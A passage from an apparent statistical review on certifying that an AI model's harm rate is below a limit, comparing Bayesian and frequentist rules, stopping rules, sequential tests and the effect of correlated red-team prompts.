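An extra harmless trial has little effect, but an extra harmful one has a large effect when n is small. With T = 1%, a single harmful output gives "unacceptable" in tests of up to 34 trials under the flat prior, but only up to five under Clopper-Pearson. With T = 0.1%, the limits are 354 and 51 trials.

StrongREJECT, with its 313 prompts, falls in this gap. If a model gives one harmful answer on it and T is 0.1%, only 4.0% of the flat-prior posterior lies below T, so the Bayesian verdict is "unacceptable". The Clopper-Pearson lower bound is 0.016%, far below T, so the frequentist test is undecided. A model with a harm rate of 0.05%, half of T, would give at least one harmful answer in 14% of runs of the benchmark, and the flat-prior rule would wrongly reject it each time.

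Clopper-Pearson seems right here, because one harmful output in 313 trials is weak evidence that the rate exceeds one in a thousand. The flat prior leads to a rejection for the same reason that it failed a model after 40 clean trials. Clopper-Pearson can never fail a model after a clean result, because its lower bound is then zero. A tester could use the flat prior to pass models and Beta(0, 1), or equivalently the Clopper-Pearson lower bound, to fail them.

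### What each method guarantees

Under the Clopper-Pearson rule, a model with any harm rate above T will get an "acceptable" verdict in at most 5% of tests. The tester can state this limit before testing starts, and it doesn't depend on prior beliefs about the model. The false acceptance rate comes closest to 5% when the harm rate is just above T, because worse models pass less often.

The Bayesian verdict instead rests on the probability that this particular model is below T, which depends on the prior.

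With a flat prior, the Bayesian rule also comes very close to the frequentist guarantee. When T = 1% and the harm rate is exactly T, the false acceptance rate is 4.0% with 500 trials, 5.004% with 298 and 5.02% with 472. It can slightly exceed 5% because the Bayesian rule applies the frequentist test as if there had been n + 1 trials instead of n. At a harm rate of T, the chance of k or fewer harmful outputs in n trials exceeds the chance in n + 1 trials by T times the chance of exactly k in n trials. The false acceptance rate therefore can't be higher than 5%/(1 − T), which is 5.05% for T = 1% and 5.005% for T = 0.1%.

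The false *rejection* rate has no such bound. In a 34-trial test with T = 1%, the flat-prior rule rejects a model whose true harm rate is exactly 1% 29% of the time, and Clopper-Pearson rejects it 4.5% of the time.

Neither guarantee gives the share of certificates that are wrong. Suppose, as an artificial example, that a regulator runs the 500-trial test on 1,000 models, of which 100 have a harm rate of 0.1% and 900 have one just above the 1% limit. About 91 of the good models pass, and so do about 36 of the bad ones. The false acceptance rate is 4%, as guaranteed, but about 28% of the certificates are wrong. The flat-prior posterior would be misleading too, because a flat prior spreads models' harm rates evenly between 0 and 100%. To estimate the share of wrong certificates correctly, the regulator would need a prior that matches the harm rates of the models developers submit.

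### AgentAssay's pass, fail and inconclusive

Bhardwaj's AgentAssay applies a frequentist three-way rule to AI agents. The tester sets a required pass rate, runs the agent n times and computes a 95% interval for the true rate. The verdict is "pass" if the whole interval is at or above the requirement, "fail" if it is entirely below, and "inconclusive" otherwise. In the paper's worked example, the requirement is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of runs. The interval starts at about 79% with 50 runs and about 83% with 100, so both tests are inconclusive. With 200 runs it starts just above 85%, and the agent passes.

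The method uses the *Wilson score interval*, an approximation that is narrower than the Clopper-Pearson interval and often closer to its nominal level. In the 200-run example, the Clopper-Pearson interval would start just under 85%, and the verdict would be "inconclusive". That difference is trivial, but the approximation is worse for rare harms. If the required pass rate is 99%, a harm limit of 1%, one failure in 17 runs gives "fail" under the Wilson rule. Yet an agent that fails exactly 1% of the time will have at least one failure in 17 runs about 16% of the time, well above the 5% significance level, which Bhardwaj defines as a cap on that error. The formal proof of the method's error limits uses Clopper-Pearson bounds, and a tester of rare harms should use them for the verdict as well. The Wilson rule is stricter about passing, at least for clean results, since it needs 381 clean runs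 where the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval needs 368.

The experiments provide little evidence about these errors. In the comparison of testing methods, every agent had a 100% pass rate, so there was no drop for a pass/fail test to detect. Bhardwaj says experiments with deliberately introduced faults are still in preparation.

### Equivalence and non-inferiority tests

Drug researchers sometimes run trials to show only that a treatment is good enough. *baymedr* (Linde and van Ravenzwaaij, 2019), a guide to software for such trials, describes two designs. An *equivalence test* checks whether the difference between two treatments lies within a margin on either side of zero. The usual method is *two one-sided tests* (TOST), one for whether the difference is above the lower margin and one for whether it is below the upper margin. The researcher claims equivalence only if both are significant.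 A *non-inferiority test* needs only one of the two, because the new treatment may be better than the old one by any amount.

Certifying a harm rate is closest to a non-inferiority test that uses a fixed limit T instead of a rival treatment. The Clopper-Pearson condition for passing, U below T, is this one-sided test at the 5% level. TOST has only two outcomes, equivalence and no equivalence, so it can't distinguish evidence that the rate is too high from inconclusive evidence. *Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance* (Isager and Fitzgerald, 2024) extends TOST to check whether an effect is significantly below, within or above the limits. A harm rate can't be too low, so certification needs only the tests for whether it is below or above T.

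AgentAssay's method for comparing an agent's new version with its old one is less sound than its single-version rule. It passes the new version if the test finds no significant drop *and* the sample was large enough to have had a good chance of finding one. Suppose the smallest drop that matters is 10 percentage points, and the old version succeeds in 194 of 215 runs and the new one in 183. The drop of 5.1 points is not quite significant (p = 0.053), and 215 runs per version satisfies Bhardwaj's formula for a 90% baseline, so the new version passes even though the data point to a real decline. A non-inferiority test would not pass it, because a 95% upper bound on the drop is 10.3 points. Campbell and Gustafson (2021), in *re:Linde et al. (2021)*, call it logically flawed to infer from a non-significant result that there is no meaningful effect, even in a study with supposedly high power.

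### Bayes factors

A *Bayes factor* is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. Each probability is an average over the rates that the hypothesis allows. Kaur's likelihood ratio between a 1% and a 0.5% harm rate is the simplest case, because each hypothesis allows only one rate. On a popular scale that Linde and van Ravenzwaaij quote, a factor between 3 and 20 is "positive" evidence, one between 20 and 150 is "strong", and one above 150 is "very strong".

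Liao, Midya and Berg (2019), in *Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE)*, prove a simple link to the posterior mass. If the hypotheses are "θ is inside the ROPE" and "θ is outside it", then

Bayes factor for the ROPE = (posterior odds that θ is inside) / (prior odds that θ is inside)

With a flat prior and T = 1%, the prior odds of a harm rate below T are 1 to 99. After nine harmful outputs in 500 trials, 3.1% of the posterior lies below T, which makes the posterior odds about 1 to 31. The Bayes factor is therefore 99/31, or 3.2, in favour of a harm rate below 1%, but the model is unacceptable under the posterior-mass rule.

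Both calculations are correct. The Bayes factor compares "below 1%" with "anywhere from 1% to 100%, all equally likely". Under the second hypothesis, the model would typically have produced hundreds of harmful outputs, so nine in 500 fits it very badly. The data therefore support "below 1%" over that alternative, but the alternative poorly describes any model that someone might submit. If the flat prior runs only from 0 to 5%, the posterior hardly changes, but the prior odds become 1 to 4 and the Bayes factor falls to 0.13, or about 8 to 1 against "below 1%".

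Liao and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why the ROPE procedure is reputed to be robust to the prior. Spreading the prior more widely outside the ROPE makes the outside hypothesis predict the data worse but also raises its prior probability, and the two effects largely cancel. They also recommend reporting the posterior probability of the ROPE instead of checking whether an HDI fits inside it, because an undecided verdict doesn't show whether the HDI nearly fitted or was spread evenly across the edge.

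### Can the methods be tuned to agree?

Linde, Tendeiro and colleagues (*Decisions about equivalence*, 2023) compared three methods for showing that two groups have practically the same average: TOST, the interval rule with a 95% HDI, and a Bayes factor with a cutoff of 3 or 10. They simulated true differences from 0 to 0.5 standard deviations, with 50 to 500 cases per group and margins of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. In small samples, TOST and the interval rule never found equivalence. Even with the wider margins, they generally needed more than 250 cases per group to be useful. The Bayes factor found equivalence more often, both when the groups were equivalent and when they weren't. Linde and colleagues recommended it, especially for small studies.

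Campbell and Gustafson suspected that the Bayes factor looked better only because it allowed more errors. They reran the study with 25,000 simulated datasets for each of 1,836 scenarios, adjusting each Bayesian method to declare equivalence 5% of the time when the true difference was exactly at the margin. After this calibration, the Bayes factor, the interval rule and an improved frequentist test performed almost identically, and the width of the prior no longer mattered. TOST still did worse in small samples.

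Calibration required the HDI to hold anywhere from 34% to 94% of the posterior instead of 95%, and the Bayes factor cutoff to be between 4 and 196. Without calibration, the Bayes factor had false positive rates above 60% at the narrowest margin with a common choice of prior, whether the cutoff was 3 or 10. The interval rule's false positive rate was well below 5%.

Campbell and Gustafson also ran a version with a 50% false-positive rate at the margin, because Linde and colleagues had seemed to favour a test that is balanced there. In a safety test, a model with a harm rate just above the limit would then be certified half the time.

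Linde, Tendeiro and colleagues (2024) replied in *Practical Implications of Equating Equivalence Tests* that the calibrated results have little bearing on how people use the methods, since their own comparison had used typical decision thresholds. This is a fair point about testers who install standard software and look for a Bayes factor above 3, because they get the uncalibrated behaviour. But someone writing a protocol for certifying models can choose the cutoff and has no reason to keep a default.

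For harm counts, the agreement can be exact. Once n is fixed, the verdict depends only on k, and every sensible rule accepts low counts and rejects high ones. A rule is therefore just two whole numbers, the highest count it accepts and the lowest it rejects. With 500 trials and T = 1%, the rules so far come to this:

| Rule | Accepts | Rejects | Chance of accepting a model just above 1% | Chance of rejecting one just below 1% |
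|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mass above 95%, flat prior | 0–1 | 9 or more | 4.0% | 6.7% |
| Clopper-Pearson, 5% at each end | 0–1 | 10 or more | 4.0% | 3.1% |
| Clopper-Pearson, 2.5% at each end | 0 | 11 or more | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Bayes factor of 3, flat prior from 0 to 100% | 0–9 | 12 or more | 97% | 0.5% |
| Bayes factor of 3, flat prior from 0 to 5% | 0–4 | 8 or more | 44% | 13% |

The fourth rule would be very unsafe, because a model with a harm rate of 2%, twice the limit, would pass 46% of the time. The cutoff causes this, not the Bayes factor itself. By Liao and colleagues' formula, a posterior mass of 95% corresponds to a Bayes factor of 19 × 99 = 1,881. With that cutoff, the Bayes factor accepts the same counts as the posterior-mass rule. One harmful output gives a factor of about 2,400, which passes, and two give about 710, which doesn't.

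Göppert, Meyen and Franz note in *Allowing for Indecisive Outcomes* that the comparison by Linde and colleagues also left out the third verdict, grouping "undecided" with evidence against equivalence to match TOST's two outcomes. They reran the simulations with all three verdicts and added a confidence interval with a ROPE, the type of rule built from Clopper-Pearson bounds above. The Bayes factor was more often undecided when the groups differed than when they were equivalent, which biased it towards equivalence. Changing the cutoffs symmetrically couldn't remove this bias. The Bayesian interval rule and its frequentist counterpart didn't have it, and in *Comparing hypothesis tests using regions of support* (2024) the same researchers again suggest that these two might be preferable.

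### What is left of the choice

If the tester fixes n and calibrates the cutoffs, the same models pass under either method. The choice of method matters when n changes. Campbell and Gustafson say that one could reliably tell a frequentist from a Bayesian only by watching how they treat samples of different sizes, because the frequentist keeps the same error rate at every size. A Bayesian with a flat prior and a one-sided limit does nearly the same, but with an informative prior the error rate depends heavily on n. For example, with the prior borrowed from an earlier version's 500 trials, a model at the 1% limit passes a 127-trial test 28% of the time. It passes a 2,000-trial test only about 10% of the time, because the larger test has more new data to outweigh the old.

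The two approaches also differ in whether testers may look at the results and stop early, and in what testers can tell people acting on the verdict. "This model has a 96% chance of being below the limit" is easier to use than "a model above the limit would pass at most 5% of the time", but the first statement is only as reliable as its prior. Campbell and Gustafson consider frequentist tests easier to communicate in one respect, since people outside psychology already know them well.

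A tester can compute both figures from the same n, k and T, so it seems sensible to report both. A regulator who distrusts the prior can then rely on the false acceptance rate.

### What the FDA asks about error rates

Drug regulators have had to settle this question in practice. Under the FDA's draft guidance, a Bayesian trial typically succeeds if the posterior probability that the effect exceeds some minimum is above a set level c. This is the posterior-mass rule, and the draft describes several ways to choose c.

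One way to set the posterior probability required for success is to calibrate it so that an ineffective drug succeeds at most 2.5% of the time, the usual standard for frequentist trials. The FDA considers this potentially useful when the prior is noninformative. For a harm test with T = 1% and a flat prior, it would mean requiring a 97.5% posterior probability that the harm rate is below T, which takes 367 trials with no harm instead of the 298 needed for 95%.

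Another option is to read the posterior directly. If c is 98%, a drug that passes has at most a 2% chance of being ineffective, which may or may not be small enough in context. The FDA allows this where the prior accurately summarises what people knew before the trial. Developers can calculate how the design would perform under a range of plausible assumptions, and the draft recommends considering pessimistic ones too. It suggests calculating, among other figures, the share of successful trials in which the drug really works, which is the same calculation as the share of correct certificates among the 1,000 models above. The draft also allows c to reflect how serious each kind of mistake is, as in Schwaferts and Augustin's rule.

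The FDA says that the usual 2.5% criterion may not suit trials that borrow earlier data. The harm-rate case shows why, because full calibration cancels the benefit of the old data. To hold false acceptances to 5% with the borrowed prior above, a tester would have to raise the posterior cutoff from 95% to about 98.7%, and would then need 299 clean trials, the same number that Clopper-Pearson requires without a prior. A developer who wants credit for last year's test has to persuade the evaluator to accept a higher false acceptance rate, on the grounds that the new model is unlikely to be as bad as the calculation of that rate assumes.

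## May testers stop as soon as they have a verdict?

With T = 1%, a tester who finds two harmful outputs in 500 trials needs 127 more trials with no harmful outputs to reach a verdict of "acceptable". Running those trials gives a borderline model a second chance to pass. A model with a harm rate of exactly 1% passes the 500-trial test 4.0% of the time. With the extension, it passes 6.3% of the time, and further extensions would raise the figure again. Statisticians disagree about how much this matters, because the posterior after 627 trials is the same whether the tester planned 627 from the start or added the last 127 after seeing the first 500 results.

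### What repeated checks do to the error rate

With a flat prior and the posterior-mass rule, a model that produces zero, one, two or three harmful outputs can first pass only at trial 298, 472, 627 or 772, respectively. A tester who checks at those four points and stops at the first pass will therefore catch the same passes as one who checks after every trial.

| Check at | Harmful outputs allowed | Chance that a model at exactly 1% has passed by then |
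|---|---|---|
| 298 trials | 0 | 5.0% |
| 472 trials | 1 | 7.6% |
| 627 trials | 2 | 9.4% |
| 772 trials | 3 | 10.8% |

A model with a harm rate of exactly 1% passes at the second check but not the first if it produces exactly one harmful output in the first 298 trials (a 15.1% chance) and none in the next 174 (17.4%). This adds 2.6 percentage points to its chance of passing, and each later check adds less. But if testing can continue indefinitely, the model is certain to pass eventually, because the posterior probability keeps fluctuating and will at some point cross any fixed cutoff.

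Repeated checking increases false passes mainly for models with harm rates near the threshold. A model with a 2% harm rate passes one of the four checks 0.30% of the time, compared with 0.24% for the first check alone. For models with low harm rates, the checks greatly reduce the number of trials needed. A model with a 0.2% harm rate passes about 95% of the time and needs 425 trials on average, while a single test of 772 trials passes it 93% of the time.

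### Why a Bayesian may stop anyway

The posterior is the prior times θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, rescaled to total 1. A tester's decision to stop depends on the results so far and not directly on θ, so it multiplies the likelihood of every candidate rate by the same factor. Rescaling removes that factor and leaves the posterior unchanged. Statisticians call this the *stopping rule principle*, and Pilditch gives it as a main reason for building a stopping tool on Bayesian methods.

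A tester who accepts a model only when the posterior probability of a harm rate above T is under 5% will be wrong about fewer than 5% of accepted models, whatever the stopping rule, provided the prior matches the harm rates of the models being tested. For example, if T were 1% and harm rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, a fixed 772-trial test would accept models of which 1.8% had rates above T. Stopping as soon as a model passed would raise that share to nearly 5%, because every accepted model would have only just met the cutoff.

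The argument is weaker when harm rates are not spread evenly, and in practice they are not. The regulator in the earlier example receives 100 models with a harm rate of 0.1% and 900 with rates just above 1%. With one 500-trial test, about 28% of the certificates were wrong. With the four checks, about 99 good models and 97 bad ones would pass, so about half the certificates would be wrong. If the regulator knew the true mix and used it as the prior, the first certificate would take 569 clean trials, and checking after every trial would not be a problem.

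The dispute is mostly about how far to trust the prior, because fixing the sample size limits the damage from a bad prior and letting testers stop at any time does not.

The flat prior also makes it absurd to stop as soon as there is a verdict, because the verdict is already "unacceptable" before the first trial. Requiring at least 30 trials, a common precaution, doesn't solve the problem, because a single harmful output in the first 34 trials is still enough to fail a model. About 16% of models whose harm rate is half the limit would fail by then.

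### Three stopping rules for a coin

Kazin compared three ways to end a test. Each uses the interval rule for the verdict.

- Stop on a verdict: after at least 30 observations, stop as soon as the rule accepts or rejects the null value.
- Stop on precision: stop when the HDI is narrower than a target width, then read off whatever verdict it gives. Kruschke proposed this rule in 2015.
- Require both: stop when the HDI is narrow enough and also gives a verdict. This is Kazin's own proposal.

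The main simulation used 5,000 sequences of up to 1,500 flips of a fair coin, with a ROPE from 0.45 to 0.55 and a target width of 0.08.

| Stopping rule | Reached a verdict | Rejected the fair coin | Median flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop on a verdict | 98.2% | 6.3% | 521 |
| Stop on precision | 37.9% | 0% | 599 |
| Require both | 97.8% | 0% | 627 |

Stopping at the first verdict causes errors early in the test, when a short run of heads can push a wide interval out of the ROPE. Stopping only when the interval has narrowed to a set width, here 0.08, removes those errors but leaves 62% of tests undecided. An interval that wide fits inside a ROPE 0.10 wide only if the observed share of heads is between about 0.49 and 0.51, which happens less than 40% of the time with a fair coin after 599 flips. If the tester keeps flipping until the interval fits, almost all the undecided tests reach a verdict,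 with about 5% more flips at the median.

The precision rule reached a verdict in 82% of tests with a target width of 0.06, but in none with a target of 0.10, the full width of the ROPE. The rule that requires both precision and a verdict before stopping reached a verdict in 97% to 98% of tests at every target width, though at the widest the median test ran 41% longer than the planned minimum. Kazin points out that this rule behaves much like stopping on a verdict with a better-chosen minimum sample.

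The zero in the table is for a coin in the middle of the ROPE, but for certification the most important errors are at the edge, where a model's harm rate is close to T. When Kazin's coin had a true rate of 0.55, at that edge, stopping on a verdict wrongly rejected it about 30% of the time and accepted it about 10% of the time. Requiring both a verdict and precision gave a verdict in 19% of tests, split roughly evenly between rejections and acceptances. A single check with a 95% interval would accept such a coin about 2.5% of the time. Requiring precision therefore doesn't stop repeated checks from inflating errors at the boundary. Kazin's statement that the rule needs no correction for repeated looks is true of the posterior but not of the false acceptance rate.

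Stopping on a Bayes factor did even worse. In simulations by Kruschke that Kazin cites, a cutoff of 3 rejected just over 20% of fair coins and accepted as fair about 40% of coins that landed heads 65% of the time.

### Precision targets for a 1% limit

Kazin's settings suit a coin and can't be carried over to rare harms. The number of observations needed to reach a width ω is approximately

n ≈ 4 × 1.96² × θ(1 − θ)/ω² − 1

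For a fair coin and ω = 0.08 this gives 599. For a harm rate of 1% it gives 23, far too few to show anything about a 1% limit. (Kazin warns that the formula can understate the need in small or skewed samples, and this one is both.)

The target HDI width can't exceed the width of the ROPE, which here runs from 0 to 0.01. With ω = 0.01, the formula gives about 1,520 trials for a model with a 1% harm rate. This target never delays an "acceptable" verdict, because an HDI inside the ROPE is always narrower than the ROPE. It affects only rejections and undecided tests. Delaying acceptance requires a smaller ω. Kazin's proportion of 80% of the ROPE gives ω = 0.008, which raises the number of trials needed for a clean result from 298 to 372.

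A target width for the interval also requires far more trials than necessary for very harmful models. A model that does harm one time in five would need about 24,600 trials before its interval was 0.01 wide, although a few dozen would be enough to reject it. For harm rates, it seems better to set a minimum number of trials for acceptance and let the tester reject under a separate, stricter rule.

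### optstop

Pilditch's tool *optstop*, from the UK AI Security Institute, applies stopping on precision to language-model evaluations, which usually put each question to a model several times. It stops repeating a question when its interval is narrow enough, and stops testing the whole group of questions when the interval for the group's average is narrow enough. By default it uses 97% intervals and a width of 0.05, or 2.5 percentage points either way. It also stops when an interval has practically stopped shrinking.

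Pilditch ran nine evaluations in full, each with about 2,000 planned trials, and recorded where optstop would have stopped. Stopping there would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials. The savings were largest for evaluations with continuous scores, at 93% or more, and ranged from 59% to 84% for those with pass/fail scores. Results from the shortened and full runs differed by 0.006 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, and by 0.022 at most.

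In the ROPE check described earlier, the pooled difference was equivalent to zero within ±0.02. Pilditch also repeated the nine separate comparisons with six ROPE widths. Only one evaluation counted as equivalent at ±0.005, eight did at ±0.05, and the ninth did only at ±0.20. None counted as different at any width. These results support using optstop to save computing on ordinary scores. But a difference of 0.006 is more than half of a 1% limit, and a ROPE of ±0.02 is four times as wide as the 0–1% range that a 1% certificate concerns.

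The default width has the same problem. With a flat prior, 68 clean trials would narrow a 97% interval to a width below 0.05, and sampling would stop. The interval would then run from 0 to almost 5%, with only half of the posterior below 1%, so the estimate would meet the tool's precision standard but would not support a verdict. optstop's own prior is more elaborate and would give a somewhat different number of trials.

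Pilditch added a safeguard for rare events. When the estimated rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so the actual width must fall to 0.01. In a test on artificial data with a true rate of 0.65%, optstop without the safeguard stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7%, about four times the true rate. With the factor of five, it stopped after 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. Factors of 10 and 50 used most of the 2,000 trials and improved accuracy little.

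Three details limit how useful this is for certification. The experiment applied the safeguard to any estimate below 10%, but the default cutoff is 1%, so an early estimate of 2.7% would not trigger it by default. The safeguard also works only for low scores, so a tester who scored safe answers as 1 and harmful ones as 0 would see a 1% harm rate as a score of 99% and get no extra caution. The model behind pass/fail scores can't represent a rate below 0.25% on any question, so no number of harmless answers could certify T = 0.1%.

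### Wald's sequential test

In the 1940s, Abraham Wald designed the *sequential probability ratio test* to let testers decide while the data come in. Like Kaur's comparison of a safe rate with an unsafe one, it uses two limits. After every trial, the tester updates the likelihood ratio. Here the likelihood under the safe rate is in the numerator, so the ratio rises as evidence of safety builds up.

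Take 0.5% as safe and 1% as unsafe, and suppose the tester will tolerate passing a model at 1% in 5% of tests and failing a model at 0.5% in 20%. Each clean trial multiplies the ratio by 0.995/0.99, or about 1.005, and each harmful output halves it. Wald's approximate boundaries are

- accept when the ratio reaches (1 − 0.20)/0.05 = 16;
- reject when it falls to 0.20/(1 − 0.05) ≈ 0.21;
- keep testing while it is in between.

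A model that produces no harmful outputs passes after 551 trials, and each harmful output adds about 138 clean trials to the requirement. Three harmful outputs in the first 106 trials lead to rejection. Between the passing and rejection boundaries, the result is "undecided" and testing continues.

By Wald's approximation, a sequential test needs about 1,230 trials on average for a model with a 0.5% harm rate and about 690 for one with a 1% harm rate. A fixed test with similar error rates takes about 2,000 for either. This agrees with Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's 2026 conference paper, *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, which treats a negative finding as a one-sided test of whether a model's true success rate on a dangerous task is below a limit. They report that the sequential version gives the same guarantees as a fixed test with up to 40% fewer trials on average when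 the capability is absent. They also applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings had too few trials to support the limits implied by the accompanying policy claims.

Their paper also covers testing several capabilities at once, which is another way to give a model extra chances to pass. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests. For the 12 hazards in AILuminate and T = 1%, a clean result would then need 546 trials per hazard instead of 299. The correction matters when the tester issues a separate certificate for each hazard. It isn't needed when the tester certifies the model only if it passes on every hazard, because a dangerous model must then pass the test for its worst hazard.

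The number of trials saved by stopping early depends on the safe rate the tester chooses. If it is 0.1% instead of 0.5%, a model that produces no harmful outputs passes after 307 trials, but each harmful output adds 254 more. The tester has agreed to accept either answer for models between the two limits, and the test can run long for these models, so the protocol also needs a maximum number of trials and a rule for what to report on reaching it.

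### Tests that survive any number of looks

Wald's boundaries assume that the tester follows the planned stopping rule. Newer methods drop this assumption. The tester can check the results after every trial, pause for a month or stop because the money ran out, and still keep the error rate below 5%.

The basic tool is an *e-process*, which works like the running balance of a gambler who bets against a hypothesis. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, define it as a non-negative quantity whose expected value, if the hypothesis is true, is at most 1 at whatever moment the tester stops. Suppose the hypothesis is that the harm rate is at least 1%. The gambler starts with 1 unit and bets that the rate is really 0.5%. The balance grows by 0.995/0.99 on a clean trial and halves on a harmful one. If the rate is exactly 1%, the average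 result of a trial is

0.99 × (0.995/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.5 = 1

so the gambler gains nothing on average, and loses if the rate is higher. A theorem known as Ville's inequality says that such a balance has at most a 1 in 20 chance of *ever* reaching 20. A tester who accepts the model when the balance reaches 20 therefore makes a false acceptance in at most 5% of tests, however often they look. The balance in this example is Wald's ratio with a different boundary.

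A *confidence sequence* is a range, updated as results arrive, that with 95% probability contains the true rate throughout the whole test. An ordinary confidence interval has that guarantee only for a sample size fixed beforehand. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) builds a confidence sequence by running a separate bet against every possible rate and keeping the rates whose bets haven't yet reached the cutoff. Testers can then use this range to reach the three verdicts in the same way as with Clopper-Pearson bounds.

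The price is more trials, and how many more depends on the bet.

| Rule for T = 1% | Clean trials needed | Trials needed with one harmful output | Chance that a model at 1% ever passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mass above 95%, checked freely | 298 | 472 | 10.8% by trial 772, and rising |
| Posterior mass above 98%, four checks at most | 389 | 580 | 4.6% |
| Bet spread evenly over rates from 0 to 1% | 449 | 683 | at most 5% |
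| Bet on a rate of 0.5% | 595 | 734 | at most 5% |
| Bet spread evenly over rates from 0 to 100% | 984 | 1,262 | at most 5% |

The second row is a compromise that is still Bayesian. The tester raises the cutoff to 98% and checks the results only after 389, 580, 748 and 905 trials, allowing zero, one, two and three harmful outputs respectively. The last row uses the flat prior as a bet. It wastes most of the stake on rates like 30% or 70% and needs more than three times as many clean trials as the posterior-mass rule with the same prior.

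A careless choice of formula can cost far more. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a rule for repeatedly sampling a model's answers to a prompt and stopping when an interval for the violation rate lies wholly on one side of a limit. The half-width of the interval after n answers is

√(ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ) / 2n)

where δ is the tolerated error. This width is the same whether the observed rate is 50% or zero, so it ignores how little results vary when harm is rare. With δ = 5% and a 1% limit, it takes about 32,300 clean answers to certify the model, over a hundred times the fixed-sample figure. Rules based on the exact probabilities of the counts, like those in the table, avoid most of that cost.

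Published savings from always-valid methods come from estimating a score within a chosen width, as optstop does, rather than from certifying that a harm rate is below a threshold. *CELEUS* (2026) combines e-processes with a cheaper model that predicts the scores of unevaluated questions, and it reached a target precision with 54% to 62% fewer evaluated questions than the methods it was compared with. To generalize from a fixed pool of questions to the population behind it, the method adds a margin that depends only on the size of the pool. With 12,000 questions and half of a 5% error allowance assigned to this step, the margin is 1.35 percentage points, so the interval's upper end can't fall below 1% even if the model answers every question safely.

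Zhou and colleagues used e-processes to look for weak spots in a system, such as a subject on which its accuracy drops below a required level. They ran two bets at once, one against the claim that no weak spot exists and one against the claim that the auditor's search will find a weak spot. The system fails if the first bet succeeds and passes if the second does. Otherwise, the audit is inconclusive. In some simulations, an auditor who knew the weak spot's location needed only 15 to 25 observations to fail the system.

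Passing was necessarily slower. Zhou and colleagues prove that no always-valid test can do better than chance at passing a system before the auditor has used up the search budget set for finding a failure. The quick results also came from faults that are common within a subgroup, so they don't suggest that 20 prompts could certify a 1% harm rate. A pass is strong evidence about the model only if the auditor's search was good, since a weak search would find nothing in a bad model too.

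### Choosing a rule

A few planned checks with a raised cutoff are probably the best default for a certificate that outsiders will rely on. The tester can compute the false acceptance rate exactly before starting, and planned checks suit the usual practice of sending prompts in large batches. When a batch of 300 finishes in minutes, checking the results after each prompt saves very little time.

Wald's test makes more sense when each trial requires a lot of work, for instance a red-team campaign that takes an expert two days. The tester has to name both a safe rate and an unsafe one and follow the test's stopping boundaries.

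E-processes and confidence sequences suit testing with no natural end, such as weekly checks on a model already in use. They also suit cases where an evaluator can't rule out that the developer looked at the results during testing. Both methods need a record of every trial, because leaving out an early run with harmful outputs would break the guarantee, as it would for any other method.

Stopping once the estimate is precise enough works well for estimating a rate but poorly for showing that the rate is below a small limit. Stopping whenever the posterior supports a verdict can be fine inside a company that screens many versions of a model and has good records of how earlier versions did, since it can base its prior on those records. If one of those versions then goes to an outside evaluator, the evaluator shouldn't count the clean runs from the screening as fresh evidence, because the developer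 picked that version for having them.

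## What if trials are correlated or the judge makes mistakes?

The trial counts so far assume that trials are independent and that the judge labels every output correctly. Real red-team tests rarely meet either condition. Correlated trials carry less information than the same number of independent trials, and a judge's mistakes change the rate that the test measures.

### Prompts that come in families

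Testers often reword one harmful request, translate it or wrap it in several jailbreaks, and they may send each prompt several times because the model's answers vary. Trials based on the same request tend to end the same way, since a model that refuses one wording will probably refuse a close variant. Ten harmless results from one request are therefore weaker evidence of a low harm rate than ten from unrelated requests.

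Survey statisticians measure this similarity with the *intraclass correlation*, ρ. It is 0 if two trials from the same family are no more alike than trials from different families, and 1 if a family's trials always end the same way. With families of m trials, correlation multiplies the variance of the observed share by the *design effect*:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

The effective sample size is n divided by the design effect. If 500 trials consist of 50 families of ten and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the trials give about as much information as 263 independent ones. With T = 1% and a flat prior, seeing no harmful outcomes in 500 independent trials puts 99.3% of the posterior below T. Seeing none in 263 puts only 93.0% there, which changes the verdict from "acceptable" to "undecided".

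| ρ | Effective sample size | Posterior mass below 1% after a clean result | Chance that a model at exactly 1% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 99.3% | 4.0% |
| 0.1 | 263 | 93.0% | 10.5% |
| 0.5 | 91 | 60% | 35% |
| 1 | 50 | 40% | 61% |

The last column is for a tester who ignores the correlation and accepts up to one harmful output in 500 trials. It assumes that the families' harm rates follow a beta distribution, in which case the design effect overstates how much correlation weakens a clean result. With ρ = 0.1, a 1% model is as unlikely to produce a clean run of 500 correlated trials as a clean run of about 350 independent ones, which would still be enough to certify. But because the tester also accepts one harmful output, a 1% model passes more than twice as often as the tester believes.

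The effective sample size can never exceed the number of families divided by ρ, however many times each prompt is repeated. If ρ were 0.5 for the 313 queries that Angell and colleagues used, their answers would count as at most 626 independent trials, even at 10,000 answers per query. A tester who draws n prompts at random from the source and takes one answer to each avoids this limit, even if some prompts are far more dangerous than others. A new prompt is usually more useful than another answer to an old one for certifying a rate over a whole source.

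### A rate for every prompt

Repeated answers do show which prompts are dangerous. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, sampled GPT-4o mini's answers to the 100 harmful prompts in JailbreakBench many times and computed a separate beta posterior for each prompt's refusal rate. The model refused most of the prompts more than 95% of the time. But with 90% probability, there was at least one prompt that it refused less than 2% of the time. One such prompt adds almost a full percentage point to the average failure rate over 100 prompts, so a developer could truthfully report an average near 1% and a worst case near 100%. (A failure to refuse is not always a harmful answer.)

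A single run, in which the model gave its most likely answer to each prompt, looked better than the repeated runs, with an average refusal rate above the 95% credible interval. Kher and colleagues also tried taking more samples from the prompts whose status was least certain. This didn't reduce the sampling needed to find which prompts the model refused over 95% of the time, but with a cutoff of 80% or lower it reduced sampling by 54% to 84%.

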